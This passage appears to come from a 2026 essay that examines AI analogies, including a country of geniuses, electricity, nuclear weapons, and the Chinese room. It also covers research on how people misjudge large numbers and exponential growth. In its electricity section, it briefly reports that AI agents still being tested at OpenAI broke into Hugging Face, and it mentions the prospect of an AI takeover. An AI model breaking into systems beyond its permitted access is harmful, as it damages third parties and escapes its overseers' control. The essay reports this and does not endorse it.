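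A footnote bases the speed on AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, so the AI systems read about 60 times faster. This is a sound way to compare how fast people and models handle text, but it doesn't measure how long either takes to solve a problem. At this speed, a model that writes thirty pages of working before its answer takes about ten minutes.

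By 2026 the country had grown. *The Adolescence of Technology* asks readers to suppose that 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should make of it. It gives their speed as 10 to 100 times ours in one place and "hundreds of times" in another, and then has them take ten actions for each of ours. The choice matters:

| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent number of people |
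|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10 times | 500 million |
| 50 million | 100 times | 5 billion |

The smaller figure is a little more than the population of the European Union, and the larger one exceeds the whole world's labour force.

Amodei used the analogy to argue that governments should take the situation very seriously. He admitted that it "is not perfect", because the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. His essay asked readers to "imagine" such a country, but the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune report on it, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, left out the qualification and had Amodei saying that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

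Some readers thought even Amodei's numbers were too small. In a forum discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one of them objected that Amodei assumed five to ten years of AIs only slightly smarter than the best humans, when they would probably become far smarter and more numerous. The same reader imagined surrounding the sun with solar collectors to multiply energy production by roughly 10¹⁵. The sun emits only about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity uses, so that figure is about fifty times too high. The objection doesn't depend on the figure, because if AI can improve AI, no particular size of country is a natural stopping point.

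### When a fifth of the work can't go faster

A reader who multiplies 50 million by 100 might expect science to speed up by an enormous factor. Amodei didn't. He thought the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more, and he listed five things that would hold the geniuses back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
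- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, vastly more computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and clinical trials take time to change.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for machines with many processors. If a fraction *f* of a project can't go any faster, and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes

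1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times faster. Take a ten-year project to develop a drug, in which two years consist of waiting for patients to respond. AI makes the other eight years of work 100 times faster, so they take about a month. The project now takes 2.08 years, which is 4.8 times faster than before. Even infinitely fast geniuses couldn't get beyond 5.

| Share that can't go faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster |
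|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 |

The share of work that the geniuses can't speed up often matters more than how fast they are. If that share is half, raising their speed from 10 to 100 times ours shortens the total time only slightly.

The formula describes how long one project takes, but it doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. The slow share can also shrink. Amodei suggests AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. If better methods cut the two years of waiting to one, the whole project would go more than nine times faster.

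In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, compares an AI that develops its own successor to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head "without any outside technology needed". According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Clark has put the chance of AI reaching this point by 2028 at 60 percent. The comparison illustrates well why progress might speed itself up, but it leaves out the slow parts of the work. AI developers also need chips, electricity and the results of long training runs, and a better design doesn't make a chip factory finish sooner. How fast such a process could go depends on how much of the work is slow in this way.

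### Proofs, judgment and software

The "country of geniuses" analogy fits some of the work that AI did in 2026 well. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, which would take someone writing 100 lines a day more than 460 years.

Human experts had spent years on much shorter proofs. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked version of a 255-page proof in algebra after six years. For AI, almost none of this work is slow, because an agent can test a step in Lean immediately, without waiting for a patient or a committee, and many agents can work on different parts of the proof.

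Other decisions in research are harder to check. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving, and it may take years to find out whether a research project was a good idea.

A country of copies gains less from its numbers than a country of independent judges would. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right about 98 percent of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. The verdict of 101 copies of an equally accurate model is still right only 60 percent of the time if they all give the same one. Even 50 million copies of a poor judge would therefore be not much better than one, although Amodei allowed for copies with different extra training, which might help.

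AI can make one part of software development much faster without speeding up the whole process by as much. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and that this was already speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time needed for a new release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes the coding three times faster and nothing else changes, the whole release goes only about 1.4 times faster.

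In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is typical. AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quicker, they write, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the slow parts. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can use up the gains. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as much, neither side is better off. People who watch AI write code may therefore expect results sooner than they'll come, at least until AI can do the other work as well.

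### Electricity and the reorganised factory

Delays of this kind are central to the comparison between AI and electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool and should reject the picture of it as a separate species. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

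The historical case comes from the economist Paul David. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong recounts that inventors had built the dynamo by the 1870s, but factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around it. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. Large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory in the order of the work but required new buildings and new habits.

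Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. They point out in their guide that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using its reasoning models on any given day almost a year after the first one was released. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

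"Electricity" is also a less precise comparison than it sounds. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish the light bulb from the dynamo. The light bulb made people more productive, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one, whereas the dynamo kept leading to further inventions. A technology that adds one percentage point a year to growth makes output per hour about 10 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and nearly 50 percent higher after forty. Baily and colleagues also consider the microscope, which helped scientists make other discoveries. AI agents that do research look most like the microscope, and comparing AI to electricity in factories leaves out this effect on discovery.

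*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out how each side answers the other. People who expect rapid change reply that the history of electricity should lead us to expect slow early gains even from a technology that later changes everything, and that people are adopting AI far faster than they adopted electricity. They add that a dynamo couldn't help reorganise a factory, while a capable AI might learn on the job and remove obstacles to its own use. People who expect slow change reply that regulators, liability and infrastructure would still hold AI back, however capable it was.

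Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because the obstacles lie outside the system. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though better ideas existed. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't be much better than teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities depend on their tools and data as well as their biology, and that good forecasters already do nearly as well as the available data allow. Forecasting contests should help to settle the matter because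 they can test this prediction, while no one can test whether AI is "normal".

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects to the word "normal" because Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to hand most of their big decisions to AI. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) calls it "somewhat odd" to look to history for guidance on a radical innovation, since by definition nothing quite like it has happened before, though he looks there too.

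The slow spread of electricity seems a good guide to how AI will affect productivity and jobs, because those effects depend on many firms choosing to change. It is a much poorer guide to AI attacks, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI, so it didn't help that other companies were slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which better isolation would have prevented.

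### Nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear weapons involves a much shorter time scale. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has likened an AI takeover to a nuclear war because everyone would lose in either case. The comparison suggests that governments can't wait for the first disaster and then learn from it.

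The nuclear comparison also suggests a method of control that depends on measuring material. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can measure how much is present. A trained model is a file, and anyone with a gigabit internet connection could copy all 758 gigabytes of the largest K2-Horizon model in under two hours without removing the original. In that respect the comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is. The chips that train models are more like uranium, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

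Yudkowsky compares the Riemann proof to uranium enriched to 15 percent. Enrichment gets easier as it goes on, and a plant that has reached 15 percent has already done nearly nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material. Physicists can calculate that fraction, but nobody can yet do the same for AI, so nobody knows how far toward a dangerous system a proof would be. The comparison expresses Yudkowsky's belief that little work remains but gives no evidence for it.

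Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by adding to inequality. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of attacks and accidents. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they answer a critic who agrees with them about the economy but not about the risks. The critic would let governments restrict what companies release, fearing that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas, as it already has in hacking and biology. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, which weakens their case in practice because the defences they propose need funding to work.

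### Are risk analogies arguments?

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) collected ten such comparisons, including Hinton's, and argued that people constantly mistake them for arguments. One of its main examples came from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-raised creature could turn on you, but it can't show that an AI probably will, because choosing a chimpanzee over a retriever already assumes that the AI is dangerous.

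*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* sets out the form of such an argument. Governments regulate cigarettes because they do harm; AI resembles cigarettes; therefore governments should regulate AI. The argument works only if the two are alike in the respect that justifies the regulation, and a vivid picture doesn't show that they are. Barnett accepts analogies for explaining an idea or conveying a feeling. For estimating how likely something is, he wants people to collect all the relevant cases, including the golden retrievers, and to rely on detailed arguments about AI wherever they can.

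Several readers disagreed. One thought Barnett's alternative was less different than it looked. Barnett called his picture, in which AIs grow up inside human society and learn to fit in, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, and the reader replied that choosing which trends to extend, and how, is also informal reasoning from past cases. Another pointed out that few people can follow an abstract argument without a concrete image, and proposed always giving a rival analogy beside one's own. A third said that critics should judge the point someone is making, not their choice of animal. Nobody objects when physics textbooks use shaking strings to explain electric fields, even though the two are nothing alike.

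The last reply is right about the use of analogies in explanation, which Barnett had mostly conceded. But Barnett is right about probability, because the gorillas, the ants and the chimpanzee all show that something could happen, and more animal examples wouldn't show how likely it is. Reassuring analogies have the same limit. A golden retriever is the product of thousands of years of breeding, and nobody has bred AI for anything like that long.

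### What each image implies for law

The choice of image has practical consequences, because lawyers often deal with a new technology by treating it like an old one. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI lists what each of its 55 analogies brings to policymakers' attention. Here are four of them:

| AI is like... | What the comparison emphasises |
|---|---|
| A tool | Reliability and good engineering |
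| An animal | Who is liable for what it does, and whether it deserves protection |
| Electricity | Effects across industry, and who gains or loses income |
| Nuclear weapons | Races between states, and the spread of the technology |

Maas reports that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and that each comparison leads to a different view of when autonomous weapons are legal. In the United States, a company that runs a search engine may have some protection from liability for what it shows. A chatbot's developer might share that protection if a court decides that the chatbot is like a search engine, but might be responsible for every false statement the chatbot makes about someone if the chatbot counts as the author of its answers.

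The comparison with normal technology also has legal consequences. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, concludes from it that new laws against catastrophic harm from AI would be premature, because they would probably aim at the wrong targets. A course at Aalborg University asks students of Danish policy to consider whether AI is normal, in which case Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules, or not, in which case it may need new institutions.

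Maas recommends asking what an analogy hides and what others would fit equally well, rather than looking for the correct one. He also warns that avoiding analogies doesn't solve the problem, because a precise definition can go wrong too, especially if it contains a number. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" above a fixed speed, even though computers kept getting faster. In 1999, Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the limit for some countries, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. California's law on frontier AI now covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and lawmakers will have to keep checking whether the models above that threshold are still the ones that worry them.

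## How people judge very large numbers, high speeds and steady growth

Looking up how much text a language model learned from may not help someone judge whether it is like a parrot, because most people have little feel for numbers in the billions and trillions. Experiments by economists and psychologists suggest that people easily miss a wrong scale, and that stating the right number often corrects only part of the mistake. These experiments concerned birds, budgets and epidemics, so applying them to analogies about AI takes some guesswork.

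### Paying to save birds

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to price the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, and it hired economists to test whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls how much each would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds die. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

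| Birds saved | Answers counted | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

People offered an average of 10 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds, and most of the researchers' statistical tests couldn't distinguish that increase from chance. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the simple test of whether offers rose with the number of birds. Psychologists call this effect scope neglect. In 1999 Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that picture, regardless of how many birds the question mentions. If they were right, someone who has just read that a model learned from 15 trillion tokens might likewise respond to a picture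 of one parrot and neglect the number.

The economist Richard Carson, who had led Alaska's own survey about the spill, criticized the bird study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so someone who noticed the percentages could reasonably have thought all three losses small. Economic theory also predicts only that people will pay more to save more birds, not how much more. Carson listed over 30 other tests of whether people will pay more for a larger quantity, and argued that careful surveys can usually avoid insensitivity to quantity. But he conceded that the bird study should probably count as evidence of it.

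Two other researchers gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud while answering. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122. When Carson left out the two largest individual offers, the averages rose steadily with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88. Even on this more favourable analysis, a hundredfold increase in birds raised offers by only 64 percent. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) shows that economists were still arguing that year about how large a response is adequate.

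Kevin Boyle, one of the original researchers, raised a further difficulty in a foreword to the study's 2010 edition. Shoppers normally see the alternatives side by side, whereas each person in the experiment saw only one number. People usually see an analogy for AI on its own too. Someone who reads about a man in a room doesn't also read about a room that works four trillion times faster, so nothing prompts them to ask whether the difference in speed matters.

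### Where a million goes on the way to a billion

On a one-metre line that runs from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs one millimetre from the end marked one thousand. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), Landy, Silbert and Goldin gave American adults tasks of this kind. About half placed the numbers correctly, but nearly all the others put a million roughly in the middle. They spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were successive steps in counting. They also tended to be too optimistic about imaginary policies that would barely reduce a large problem.

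Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about 35 percent of participants used equal spacing, though the samples were fairly small. Many of those who did were good at comparing 2 million with 800 million but treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. AI researchers often plot model sizes with equal spacing, which is reasonable because they care how many times larger one model is than another. It is a mistake when someone needs to know the actual amount, such as how many pages a person would have to memorise.

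Words like "million" and "billion" also distort how people judge public spending. *Too Big to Comprehend* (2019) found no difference in support for a spending bill when it cost $718 million and when it cost $718 billion. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (2022), Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues asked people to rate how well a relief package would deal with the economic effects of COVID-19. Ratings rose by about 36 points out of 100 when the payment per person increased 20-fold, from $1,200 to $24,000, but by only about 10 points when the national total increased 20-fold, from $100 billion to $2 trillion.

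Smaller numbers help people compare costs, but not by much. In another of their experiments, participants learned the costs of eight government programmes and then ranked them from memory. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, and guessing would put 14 of them in the right order on average. People who had seen national totals got 17.9 right on average, and people who had seen costs per person got 19.2. An invented unit worked about as well, so apparently people don't need to know the unit as long as the numbers are small. When the researchers expressed costs in "capitol domes" worth $20 million each, the average was 19.9, compared with 18.3 for national totals.

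A single reference point can correct how people judge an unfamiliar scale. In *Straightening Up*, Matthews and Chesney (2011) asked students to place ordinary numbers on a line that ended at 0.999 × 10⁴·⁵, which is about 31,600. Hardly anyone can work that out at a glance, and most people in a trial run assumed it was about 10,000. The students spread the smaller numbers nearly three times too far and squeezed the larger ones together at the right-hand end. After seeing one slide that marked 16,000 near the middle, they placed the numbers almost perfectly.

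The students could handle the numbers once they knew where the line ended. People who hear that a model has read "a huge amount" may likewise imagine a limit that is far too low, such as a large library. A comparison can supply the missing reference point. Nautilus describes research at Microsoft in which comparisons such as "about 1 firearm for every person in the United States" helped people remember figures, estimate new ones and notice false ones. *Dealing with Big Numbers* reports that lining up magnitudes step by step improved people's estimates of very long times and distances.

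### Converting speed into time

High speeds are easier to grasp as waiting times, because "a million times faster" and "a billion times faster" both just sound very fast. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared a million seconds, which is nearly 12 days, with a billion seconds, which is almost 32 years, because everybody understands that comparison. So if a machine does a calculation in one second, a person a million times slower would finish it within two weeks, while a person a billion times slower would need most of a working lifetime.

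People also overestimate the time saved by speeding up something that is already fast, as the psychologist Ola Svenson found. If an analysis takes a person 100 days, an AI working 10 times as fast finishes in 10 days, which saves 90. An AI working 100 times as fast finishes in one day, which saves only nine more, although going from 10 to 100 sounds like the bigger improvement. The extra saving is this small even if every part of the work speeds up equally.

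### Growth that looks slow at first

In the classic 1975 experiment on steady growth, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In some versions, two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

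People don't simply draw a straight line. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a 1978 paper by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, they multiply by a constant factor that is much too small. If the true factor is *e*ᵇ, theirs is about *e*^(β*b*), with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, *b* is 1, so even with β at 0.2 they would multiply by 1.22 each year:

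148 × 1.22⁵ ≈ 400

Showing people more of a growing series didn't make their estimates more accurate. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) found much smaller errors when the series was inverted so that the figures fell, for example by reporting land per person instead of people per square mile. Even then, only about a quarter of people got numerical series right.

In *On getting it right by being wrong* (2022), Hamann argues that the 1975 experiment was flawed, although its conclusion may be correct. The evidence for that conclusion no longer depends on the experiment. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele told people that a disease had 974 cases and asked how many there would be after 30 days. They gave some participants the daily growth rate (9 or 26 percent) and others the equivalent doubling time (8 or 3 days). They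 also asked how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the disease from the faster rate to the slower one.

| Question | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after slow growth | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Cases after fast growth | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 8,600 | 82,000 | about 985,000 |

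Describing growth in doubling times made people's estimates much better, but most people still badly underestimated fast growth. Knowing that people make this error didn't prevent it either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83 percent of one group expected other people to guess too low, yet the group's own guesses were too low. People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average.

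The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown exponentially. If it quadruples every year, it will be 1,024 times as large after five years. Someone who adds the first year's increase five times would expect it to be only 16 times as large. The larger figure is right only if growth continues at the same rate, and exponential growth can slow, as it does in epidemics when they run out of people to infect. The figure also measures only the computing power used in training, not how capable the resulting models will be.

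### Are billions beyond intuition?

Philosophers have argued about whether to trust intuitions about huge numbers. Much of the dispute concerns what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. If the best world is the one with the most total happiness, then a world of ten billion very happy people is worse than one with enough people whose lives are barely worth living. For example, ten trillion lives that count for 1 each add up to ten times as much happiness as ten billion lives that count for 100 each. Most people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

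John Broome replied in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, so they can't rely on intuition for the truth about such cases. Michael Huemer agreed in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008) and said that people are also bad at seeing how very small amounts add up. The bird study gives this argument some support. A person whose reaction barely changes between 2,000 and 200,000 birds might well feel that no number of meagre lives could be enough, whether or not that is true.

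Parfit had anticipated the objection. He thought we need only imagine a life barely worth living and then imagine very many of them, and that we can do both. Theron Pummer offered a different defence in "Intuitions about Large Number Cases" (2013). Many people believe that no number of mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of torture for one person. Pummer argued that this belief has decent intuitive support that doesn't depend on grasping the number.

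Pummer's general point seems right, since nobody has to picture a trillion even numbers to know that their sum is even. But that can be proved, whereas the ethical claim that no number would be enough is often what is in dispute. Broome's objection is therefore strongest against someone who relies on picturing the two worlds and comparing them. Searle's claim that no quantity of symbol manipulation adds up to meaning can be defended in Pummer's way, because Searle's argument about chess and the stock market doesn't depend on imagining how many symbols there are.

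### What forecasters expected of AI

Experts who work with the numbers every day have also misjudged AI. From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. Three of the questions were about AI scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

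| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One unlikely event doesn't make a forecast bad, since events with a probability of 8.6 percent should happen about one time in twelve. But all four forecasts erred in the same direction. By the superforecasters' own figures, the chance of all four results happening was at most 2.3 percent, because it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The four mistakes aren't independent, however, since anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all of them.

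The same people were too optimistic about other technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. If they generally failed to appreciate rapid growth, they would have underestimated these technologies too, so that failure can't be the whole explanation for their forecasts about AI.

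Experts on AI have often erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

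These errors don't show that analogies caused them. The published tournament results don't record whether forecasters thought of language models as parrots, autocomplete or something else, and the forecasters may have gone wrong for other reasons, such as not foreseeing how much companies would spend or how much new training methods would help. Hinton and Musk understood the systems they were talking about well enough not to need an analogy.

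According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks than the others, so short-term accuracy was a poor guide to whose fears to believe. Individual superforecasters and specialists also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or rare events that didn't happen. The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a probability of 1 percent and specialists 9 percent.

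## When thought experiments mislead

Researchers can check people's guesses about an epidemic against the right answer, but nobody has an independent way to find out whether the man and the rule book in the Chinese room form a system that understands Chinese. Philosophers have instead looked for faults in how thought experiments work. Many of these faults get worse when a story changes the scale of something.

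### Intuition pumps and their settings

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett coined the phrase "intuition pump" while discussing the Chinese room with Hofstadter, and used it in his first reply to Searle in 1980. An intuition pump draws attention to a few features of a case and away from details that are hard to follow. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this in principle and built many himself, but an intuition pump misleads when the missing details would have changed the verdict. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagined the room discussing a joke, which would require a program that knew a great deal about the world and about people. Searle never denied that the program could have this knowledge, but a reader who pictures a man shuffling symbols is unlikely to think of it.

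Hofstadter and Dennett had suggested a remedy in their 1981 reflection on Searle's paper. They treated his thought experiment as a device with five knobs, each of which Searle had left in one position.

| Knob | Searle's setting | Some other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Nerve cells, water pipes |
| Accuracy in copying a brain | Concepts and ideas | Single cells, atoms |
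| Physical size | A room | A thimble |
| Operator | A person | A demon small enough to work inside a brain |
| Speed | A step every few seconds | Millions of steps in a microsecond |

Changing one feature of a thought experiment at a time shows which features the verdict depends on. The philosopher John Haugeland, for example, imagined a woman who speaks Chinese but whose nerve cells can no longer signal to one another. A tiny, very fast demon runs between them and sets off each cell at the right moment. Most people would say that the woman still understands Chinese, whether or not the demon does. Searle accepted this, but said that her cells still had the right causal powers and only needed the demon's help.

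The encyclopedia describes a harder case, in which surgeons replace Otto's failing nerve cells one by one with artificial ones. Searle, sitting in his room, unknowingly controls these by radio. Otto behaves exactly as before. If Searle is right, Otto should at some point stop understanding what he says, but it's hard to say when, or whether he would notice.

Searle changed his own thought experiment when critics proposed simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the symbols with water pipes and had the man in the room open and close valves. He thought it obvious that nothing in this room understood Chinese. As the encyclopedia points out, he was now relying on a sense that plumbing can't understand anything, rather than on the man's ignorance of Chinese, since the man was just helping the water flow.

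This method can show that a verdict depends on a setting, but not which setting gives the right verdict. If people judge that a fast room understands and a slow one doesn't, they may be wrong about either room.

### Missing background and unusual cases

Derek Parfit imagined people who split in two like amoebas, and asked which of the two, if either, would be the original person. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected in 1988 that we wouldn't know what to say about such people, because the story leaves out the background. In a world where people often split, marriage and inheritance would have to work differently, and the idea of a person might change too. Wilkes added that scientific laws are connected, so changing one fact changes others that the storyteller hasn't mentioned.

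The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) argues that Wilkes went too far in wanting philosophers to stick to what is scientifically possible. Physicists, for example, can learn a lot by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. When a thought experiment lacks background, the entry recommends supplying more of the relevant details.

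In the Chinese room, those details conflict. Suppose we speed the man up until he runs a model with 8 billion parameters at 100 tokens a second. He now has to do 800 billion steps a second. If his pen moves just one centimetre per step, it travels at

8 × 10¹¹ steps per second × 0.01 metres = 8 × 10⁹ metres per second

or about 27 times the speed of light. We can keep the man or the speed of the machine, but not both, and a reader who imagines "the same man, only faster" is imagining something else.

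Edouard Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), explained that such cases are hard to judge because philosophers' examples tend to be unusual and often separate features that normally go together. People learned to use the word "understand" for other people, who gave sensible answers but also had a body, a childhood and a normal speed of thought. Searle kept the sensible answers and removed nearly everything else, so ordinary practice with the word is a poor guide to his case. Chatbots have since made fluent conversation without a body common, but talking to them gives people little practice at judging understanding, because nobody can tell them whether they judged correctly.

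### The argument inside the story

Another way to find the fault in a thought experiment is to ignore the imagined scene and examine the reasoning. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton argues that every thought experiment is really an argument, so one that goes wrong contains either a false premise or a bad inference.

Galileo's best-known thought experiment works even if readers misjudge the sizes of the objects in it. If heavy things fall faster than light ones, a musket ball tied to a cannonball should slow the cannonball down. But the two together are heavier than the cannonball alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. This contradiction refutes the assumption that heavy things fall faster, and it arises whatever the two balls weigh.

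Norton's helicopter shows what can happen when the conclusion does depend on size. A rotor that pushes down a mass *m* of air each second at speed *v* produces a lift of *mv*. If we double the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If we also halve its speed of rotation, it moves 2*m* of air each second at speed *v*/2, so the lift stays the same. After *n* doublings, the lift is

2ⁿ*m* × *v*/2ⁿ = *mv*

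A rotor that isn't turning produces no lift at any size, so an infinitely large one shouldn't either. Yet if we keep making the rotor larger and slower forever, we seem to end up with one that is infinitely large, doesn't turn, and still lifts the helicopter. The mistake is in the last step of that argument. Every rotor in the series turns, however slowly, and what is true of all of them needn't be true of a rotor that has stopped.

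The encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room puts Searle's story into a similar form:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The scale affects the second premise, because the "I" who runs the program can't be an ordinary person.

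Searle denied that he was relying on intuition, telling his critics in 1980 that it was a plain fact that he didn't understand Chinese. The philosopher Larry Hauser later accused him of concluding too quickly that he understood nothing because he seemed to understand nothing, since a person might understand something without being aware of it. Searle's better defence is that his general argument rests on a premise about syntax and meaning, and that his chess and stock-market example supports this premise without any intuition about the man in the room.

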